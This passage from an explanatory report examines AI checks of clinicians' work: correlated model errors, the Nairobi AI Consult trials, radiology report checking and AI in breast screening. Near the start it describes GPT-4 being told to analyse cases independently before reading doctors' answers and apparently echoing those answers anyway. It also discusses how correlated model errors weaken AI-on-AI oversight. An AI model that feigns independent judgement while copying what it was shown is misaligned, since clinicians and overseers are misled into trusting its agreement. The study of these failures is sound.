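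There is better evidence that a person and a model can influence each other during the work. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. For 27 of the doctors, the model gave its diagnoses first. The other 43 first wrote down their own answers, using ordinary references. They then pasted these into the model along with the case, read its response, and could revise their answers.

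Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the doctors an average of 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second. Before consulting the model, the second group averaged 75%. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance, although doctors scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the model went first. The model alone scored 87%, so there is no sign that the doctors improved on its accuracy.

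Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. They suspected from the transcripts that it was not doing so, and after the trial they examined a sample of 58 cases. When the model had already seen the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. For comparison, they checked analyses that the model had produced before seeing any doctor's answers against the diagnoses that doctors in the other group had given for the same patients. These analyses included all three diagnoses in only 3% of cases. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

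The sample was small, with 29 cases from each group, and covered only two of the six patients. The comparison also did not count errors, so many of the diagnoses that the model repeated may have been right, and the doctors in this group still improved after reading its response. But 14 cases against 1 is a large difference, and it suggests that agreement from a model that has already read a doctor's answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

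This finding is especially awkward for filters, because a filter has to read a person's work to check it. Telling the model to ignore the doctor's answer was evidently not enough. Software could instead withhold the doctor's answer until the model has submitted its own, at least where the facts of the case are available separately.

### Do people and models fail differently?

The strongest evidence that two checks catch less than their separate scores suggest comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The study used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit and solve cases, and more than 40,000 answers from physicians. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five possible diagnoses for every case.

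The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When both put a wrong diagnosis first, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to have chosen the same one. Adding one physician's answer improved every model's results, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician.

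Two checks can fail differently without failing independently. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so if their misses had been independent of the models', they would also have named it in about 51% of the cases that a model missed. The published percentages imply that the most accurate model and a physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses is therefore about 0.3, three times that in Amoei and colleagues' hypothetical example.

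For a filter, this figure may be too pessimistic. Suppose a doctor diagnoses pneumonia, the model's diagnosis is heart failure, and the patient actually has a blood clot in the lung. A filter based on this model would still correctly flag the doctor's answer, even though its suggested replacement is also wrong. The filter would miss the error only if the model's diagnosis were also pneumonia, or if it rated pneumonia plausible enough to accept. Physicians and models tend to choose different wrong answers, so a filter can help even when the model is wrong, provided the doctor reconsiders the case instead of just accepting the suggestion.

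The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over ordinary ones. Current models would miss far fewer of these diagnoses. The study cannot show whether they would still miss diagnoses that physicians find easy or ones that nearly everyone gets wrong.

### Would several models be better than one?

Recent work suggests that when one model misses too many errors, adding a second from another company helps much less than adding a checker whose mistakes are independent of the first model's.

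In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models were more likely to match when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

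Newer models fit the pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. According to the formula, two models that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong about 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second model would be right on only about 40% of the comparisons the first got wrong, despite being right on 92% overall.

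A standard formula converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* models with an average error correlation of *r*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%.

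The answer key in that test was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But Kohli found about two effective votes again on a task with definite answers, so ambiguity does not explain the result. Differences in how much people disagreed on the items accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved, or 13.5% when the items were sorted more finely. This is mildly encouraging for pairing a model with a person, since it suggests that people do not share all of the blind spots the models have in common.

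People also seem more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that panels of people had roughly twice as many effective votes as panels of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a larger difference in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Choosing models only for their independence does not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that small open models shared few errors with frontier models (a correlation of 0.07). On one set of comparisons, however, a majority vote of eleven mixed models was right 91.5% of the time, while three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% alone. The small models made too many errors on that set for their independence to help. On a second, harder set, the mixed group did slightly better than the three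 frontier models, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

Models can also be combined without voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A team could try to use this by flagging a document whenever any model objects, though it would then have to deal with every model's false alarms.

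Suppose two models each miss 20% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of clean documents, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses and between their false flags. If the team acts on a flag from either model, it misses 12% of errors and flags 14.5% of clean documents. If it requires both models to agree, as in the New York test described earlier, it flags only 5.5% of clean documents but misses 28% of errors. If the models' mistakes were independent, the team would miss only 4% of errors under the first rule and flag only 1% of clean documents under the second. A second model can still be worth having, but correlated mistakes make it a weaker safeguard than its own score suggests.

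Zöller and colleagues got a somewhat better result from stacking. Their five models together were more likely than any single model to include the correct diagnosis in a list of five, but when only the first diagnosis counted, the group only matched the best model. This fits the Colombian result. Several models produce a better set of possibilities than one does, but they have trouble picking the right one.

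None of these studies asked models to find mistakes in a person's work, so the correlations for filters could be higher or lower. These correlations may matter most when the person drafted the work with a language model, since the filter then has to find another model's errors. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by using one model's answers to mark another's. The marker accepted wrong answers that it shared, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. Using a filter from a different company may not help much. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google.

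## Do fewer errors remain when clinics and hospitals add a language-model check?

The best evidence on how much a filter still helps in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor present. Since 2024, a language-model tool called AI Consult has checked the officers' notes.

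In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer named Vyonne Njeri describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box on her screen showed an alert to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh, and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The model could not hear the whoosh, but it flagged a heart rate in the record that didn't fit a cold. A text filter can sometimes help with an omission by prompting the clinician to examine the patient again.

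### A button that clinicians had to press

The first version of AI Consult ran only when a clinician pressed a button and chose a type of feedback. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits in 2024, with use rising from 4% to 47% over eight months. A clinician who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to press the button, and the researchers warn that such overconfidence limits any tool that people have to ask for help.

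Clinicians who asked for the model's feedback often made no changes after receiving it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the fullest type of feedback. The model's response entirely or mostly addressed the problems in the notes in 97% of visits, but clinicians changed nothing in 62%. The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the original notes, but judged that the tool had reduced or removed a risk in only 118 visits.

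The model also made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted 67 of them at least in part. Most of these recommendations raised only minor concerns, and follow-up reviews found no harm to patients. Still, 67 is a lot compared with 118. Clinicians may have adopted so many of the potentially harmful recommendations because nearly half of them were for inappropriate medicines, and adding a medicine to a plan is easier than taking a fuller history.

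### A check that runs by itself

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs automatically whenever clinicians finish typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and move on. Penda had considered running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but in testing, clinicians had usually explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change it.

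The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell, which clinicians can ignore, means a moderate concern. A red pop-up, which they must acknowledge, means a safety-critical problem. Penda added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

Penda set the thresholds by writing definitions and examples into the prompt. A record without vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, gets a red alert, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues describe these alerts as medically reasonable, but acting on them all would have required far more detailed notes than the clinics normally kept, so Penda relaxed the rule for patient history.

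Other needless alerts had simpler causes. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda does not routinely take these readings. In testing, acknowledging a red alert could trigger another check of unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. Penda fixed these problems to prevent alert fatigue. It also had to speed up the software, because responses slowed when many clinicians used it at once.

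### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits made between January and April 2025. They had 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked there or at Penda.

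In the main part of the study, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. The published figures imply that the share of visits in which the physicians found a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share in which they found a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

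The filter missed some of those errors. When its final verdict on the treatment was green, physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when the verdict was red. For the choice of tests, the error rate was almost the same whether the verdict was red (29%) or green (31%). But pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance about whether it contained an error, so some of these errors were matters of opinion. Random disagreement like this would tend to hide a real benefit rather than create a false one.

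Clinicians also left many alerts unresolved, especially at first. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access to it, so Korom and colleagues could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Some alerts did not appear reliably, some clinicians did not realise that red meant serious, and some wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

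Penda responded by appointing a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others. It also told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%. The coaching probably helped, but the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, and Penda had also been fixing the software.

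One result is evidence against the worry that a filter makes people careless. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that got a red alert on the first check of any part of the record fell from 45% to 35%. Among those without it, the share stayed at 45% to 50%. If clinicians had been relying on the tool to catch their mistakes, these alerts should have become more common. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians learned from the feedback. The clinicians may also have learned what the tool looks for, since their notes grew longer. The study was too short to show whether skills fade over years.

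The improvement came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which matters in a busy clinic.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

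Penda's safety reports include one death in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The silent version had raised several red alerts, but nobody could see them. The death in the group with the tool was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen. The tool recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not always appear in the first month, when this visit took place, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

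### A trial that counted treatment failures

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began a randomized trial of whether the tool helped patients. They assigned 52 clinical officers to use it and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know the assignments phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event.

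Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the result is consistent with no effect.

The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups saw patients at different clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, treated 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the others. Pipeline treated 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the group with more patients there will look worse. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

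| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but its patients' combined failure rate is higher because half of them went to Clinic B, where failures are common. Adjustment removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. Something similar probably happened in Nairobi, although differences between clinicians could also have contributed.

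The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it needs careful wording. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the recorded failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool, but these are not 14 independent results, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

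The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The main confidence interval only just excludes an effect that large, and the interval in a second analysis reached 0.50. A much larger benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is entirely possible. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

Confirming a 23% reduction would take roughly 50,000 patients, based on scaling up the trial's own calculation. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 to detect a meaningful difference. The required number depends heavily on how small a difference counts as meaningful. Since the model costs about 4 cents per patient, even a small benefit could be worth paying for.

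Better decisions might not show up as fewer failures for several reasons. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the harm from untreated high blood pressure. And clinicians in the comparison group may have kept good habits from earlier versions of the tool, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

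The decisions may also have improved less than the notes. The panel rated 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were over 70% higher with the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues saw no clear improvement on specific tasks. Patients with a fever received appropriate antibiotic treatment, which could mean no antibiotics, in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% without it. Some of these groups were too small to rule out a benefit, but the results don't support the better ratings either.

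The Nigerian study found a similar gap between academic physicians' ratings of notes and the judgement of on-site physicians who had met the patients. Both groups rated the care plans of 59 patients. By the academics' ratings, the model's feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. By the on-site physicians' ratings, the reduction was under 4 points, which could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics saw more value in the extra treatment. The academics may have been right about the long-term risks.

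Doctors can also consult a model directly. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial in which general cardiologists made fewer errors when they worked with a model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, and usually noticed them. This is encouraging evidence that doctors can reject bad advice, but these cardiologists questioned the assistant themselves, whereas a background check interrupts a clinic visit.

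### What happened to 1,000 red alerts

The Nairobi panel also reviewed the model's advice in 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel then judged whether each decision to follow or not follow the advice was justified.

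| What the clinician did | Alerts | Decisions the panel thought unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 214 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 716 (71.6%) |

Most of the unjustified decisions were therefore cases in which the clinician followed some of the alert's recommendations. Alerts often contain several. In an example that OpenAI published, the tool flagged blood results that showed anaemia in a patient whose only diagnosis was tonsillitis. It recommended revising the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering further tests and adding anaemia to the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses but left the list of tests unchanged.

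The panel approved of nearly all the advice, so bad advice can't explain most of these decisions. Clinicians also had to acknowledge red alerts, so they had probably seen most of them. In the formula from the first section, the main loss seems to be in *c*, the share of errors that people correctly fix after reading the flag. The trial also added no incentives to act on alerts, whereas in the earlier study Penda had coached clinicians and compared their results.

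The panel may have been too harsh, because it worked from the records. Clinicians may not write down that a patient can't afford a test or has refused a medicine. Advice can also be appropriate without being useful. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong. One clinician complained to Korom and colleagues that the tool objected to injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. The 71.6% is probably an overestimate, but clinicians still left a lot of good advice unused.

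### The 80% drop in Wuhan

RadCLARE appears to have done much better. The Wuhan hospital's measured error rate fell from 4.19% to 0.85%, a drop of 80%. Part of the difference is that radiologists can correct a misspelt word in seconds, while a clinical officer may have to re-examine a patient or change a plan. The way the researchers measured the drop also matters.

Pan and colleagues had no comparison group, so any other change at the hospital around July 2023 could have affected the result. But the rate fell for every type of scan, from 1.72% to 0.40% for X-rays, 4.29% to 0.84% for CT and 7.57% to 1.63% for MRI. It also fell in both day and night reports, and for both senior and less senior radiologists. It is hard to think of another change that would do all this at once, so the program probably caused most of the measured drop. Several radiologists said the warnings had made them more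 careful, which seems to have happened with the clinicians in Nairobi too.

A harder problem is that the program itself probably counted the errors, as the first section noted. In that section's notation, a filter that counts errors finds *se* per 1,000 reports before it is introduced and *se*(1 − *vc*) afterwards. The count falls by a fraction *vc*, the share of flagged errors that people read and correctly fix, while the true number of errors falls by a fraction *svc*. The filter's sensitivity, *s*, cancels out of the measured drop, so the count gives no information about the errors the filter misses.

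In Wuhan this may not matter much for the kinds of error the program was built to find. If its sensitivity is 86%, as in the hand-checked sample, a measured drop of 80% means a true drop of about 69%. With a worse filter, the same method could be very misleading. If a filter found only 10% of errors and people fixed every one, the count would fall to zero while 90% of the errors remained. The count also falls when someone rewords a correct sentence to clear a false alarm.

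The hand-checked sample doesn't settle the matter, because its 506 errors in 1,000 supposedly random reports don't fit an error rate of 4.19%. Missed errors can't explain the mismatch. If half of all reports had been faulty and the program had caught 86% of those, it would have counted errors in about 44% of reports.

The false-alarm rate is also inconsistent with the claim that 4.19% of the year's reports contained errors. The program wrongly flagged 12% of the clean reports in the sample. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged more than 11% of the year's reports.

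The most likely explanation is that the sample contained extra faulty reports so that the researchers could test the program on enough errors of each kind. The mix of errors supports this. Spelling mistakes made up 61% of the errors in the sample but 89% of those counted over the year, while confusions of left and right made up 7% in the sample and 1.4% over the year. A true error rate near 4% is also more believable than one near 50%, since the radiologists who checked the Kunming reports by hand found errors in 4.6% of them. If this explanation is right, the program must raise far fewer false alarms in daily use than in the sample, unless staff removed them before counting.

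Pan and colleagues could have measured the change by having radiologists read a random sample of 2,000 reports from each period, without knowing which period each report came from. If the published rates are right, the radiologists would find about 84 faulty reports from the earlier period and 17 from the later one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They would also find errors that the program had missed.

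### How much the choice of judge matters

The first Nairobi study measured the same rollout in several ways, so it shows how much the result depends on who or what counts the errors.

| Judge | What it counted | Reduction with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Visits ending with an unresolved red alert | About 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Treatment errors | 21.5% |
| o3 | Treatment errors | 19.1% |
| Physicians | Treatment errors | 12.7% |

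The top row is not directly comparable with the others, because red alerts cover more than treatment and leave out less serious problems. But GPT-4.1 and o3, two other OpenAI models, had the same instructions as the physicians, and their ratings still showed a larger improvement than the physicians' did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians using the tool had in effect been writing for a language model, and that other language models therefore graded their notes higher.

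On individual cases, the models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. A model can agree this well and still favour notes written with a similar model's help, because a small bias towards one group hardly changes its agreement on individual cases. If Penda had tracked only its red alerts, it might have concluded that the tool had halved serious errors, but physicians who read the notes found about an eighth fewer treatment errors.

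## What does breast screening show about adding a computer reader?

Radiologists have used software to check mammograms since the late 1990s, so breast screening has an unusually long record of computers checking people's work. Unlike a text filter, the software examines the X-ray itself, so it can catch a tumour that nobody noticed. Screening finds only about five cancers per 1,000 women, so false alarms are as hard to avoid as with rare errors in text.

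Missed cancers also tend to be found later. Doctors call a cancer an interval cancer if it is diagnosed after a normal mammogram and before the next screening. The frequency of these cancers is the closest thing in this field to a remaining error rate, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* calls it a central measure of how effective screening is.

Not every interval cancer results from a radiologist's mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. If that is typical, a filter that only pointed radiologists to signs they could already recognise would prevent at most about a third of interval cancers.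 Counting interval cancers also leaves out slow-growing tumours that radiologists miss at one screening and find at the next.

### Computer-aided detection

The first programs, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on a mammogram. The radiologist read the image, looked at the marks and decided whether any needed follow-up. American regulators approved CAD in 1998 after promising laboratory tests on selected mammograms. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered.

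AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes two early studies that disagreed. In one, from 2007, Joshua Fenton's team examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, the share of women without cancer who got a false alarm rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had been screened with the software, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

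In the other study, Gromet found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls (women called back for more tests). Gromet argued that CAD offered a benefit comparable to that of a second radiologist, whom most American practices could not afford.

A much larger study found no benefit. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. The researchers used cancer registries to find cancers that radiologists had missed. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was nearly the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. There were 0.76 interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without it, a difference that could be due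 to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases. They mention an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible tumours if the software had not marked them. That fits the later NHS experiment on cancers that the software missed.

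Their other explanation is the number of false marks. On the most optimistic view, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to do so. Recalls were more common with CAD in the 2007 study but not in the 2015 one. Perhaps radiologists had learned by then to dismiss nearly all the marks, which would explain why they neither raised more false alarms nor found more cancers.

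CAD did seem to help radiologists find more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Lehman and colleagues counted 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without it. Fenton's team thought this might be because the software tended to mark calcifications, tiny mineral deposits that can accompany DCIS. Finding more DCIS is a mixed benefit because some cases become invasive but others would never harm the patient.

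### The Swedish trial

Newer programs use neural networks trained on large collections of mammograms. The best test of such a program is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the comparison group, as is standard in Europe.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the AI group's procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher, but it hid the marks until radiologists turned them on, which they were told to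 do only after reading the images themselves.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Hernström and colleagues had told them to recall women whose AI scores were in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

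The interval cancer figures in the last row come from the trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. It did show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, as it was designed to, which is still a good result for a method that saves so much work.

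Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This is less independent evidence than it looks, because they calculate sensitivity as

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Finding more cancers raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 338 cancers found and 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement would have occurred without any fall in interval cancers.

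Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Some of the rest were probably cancers that the next screening would have found, and some may never have caused harm. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes, and low-grade DCIS did not increase. If AI mainly found cancers earlier, the next round of screening should find fewer in the group screened with AI.

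The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences favor the AI group, but the numbers are small. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction in interval cancers at Swedish rates. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun for EDITH, a British trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women. EDITH could show whether the results hold outside Sweden. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that MASAI tested one AI system with one type of machine, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

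### The German safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites that shows more directly what happens to individual flags. The study evaluated a program made by Vara, which employed some of the researchers. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the program.

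The program labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Each of the two radiologists first read the images without any marks. If one of them judged an examination normal but the program had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed where to look, and the radiologist had to either change the assessment or reject the alert. If either radiologist thought an examination suspicious, a group that included both of them and a senior colleague decided whether to recall the woman.

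| Step | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the program | 260,739 | |
| The program rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| A radiologist had read them as normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| The group recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

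About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which is high precision for something so rare. These 204 cancers made up 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those the program had not labelled either way. At that rate, the 2,233 alerts added roughly 43 hours of reading, or about 13 minutes for each of the 204 cancers.

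Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because the other radiologist may have already marked some of the examinations as suspicious. So 204 is an upper limit on the number of detections the alerts added directly.

Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts. Some of the women whose alerts were rejected may have had cancer, but it will take two to three years of follow-up to find out. The study as a whole did not yet have data on interval cancers either.

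Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls stayed about the same. These rates are adjusted because some radiologists read the examinations labelled "normal" with the program and switched to other software for the rest, which left fewer suspicious cases in the AI group. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method with simulations and several other analyses, but a randomized trial would have avoided the problem.

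More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that AI helps radiologists find the cancers that matter most.

The "normal" labels could also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each of these examinations and found 20 cancers among 154,891 of them. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 among the 107,164 examinations that the program rated normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so the labels may have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. But the difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and it is not adjusted for which radiologists read the images. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% against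 1.1%), which does not suggest carelessness. Even if the loss was real, it was much smaller than the likely gain from the alerts.

### What changed between the generations?

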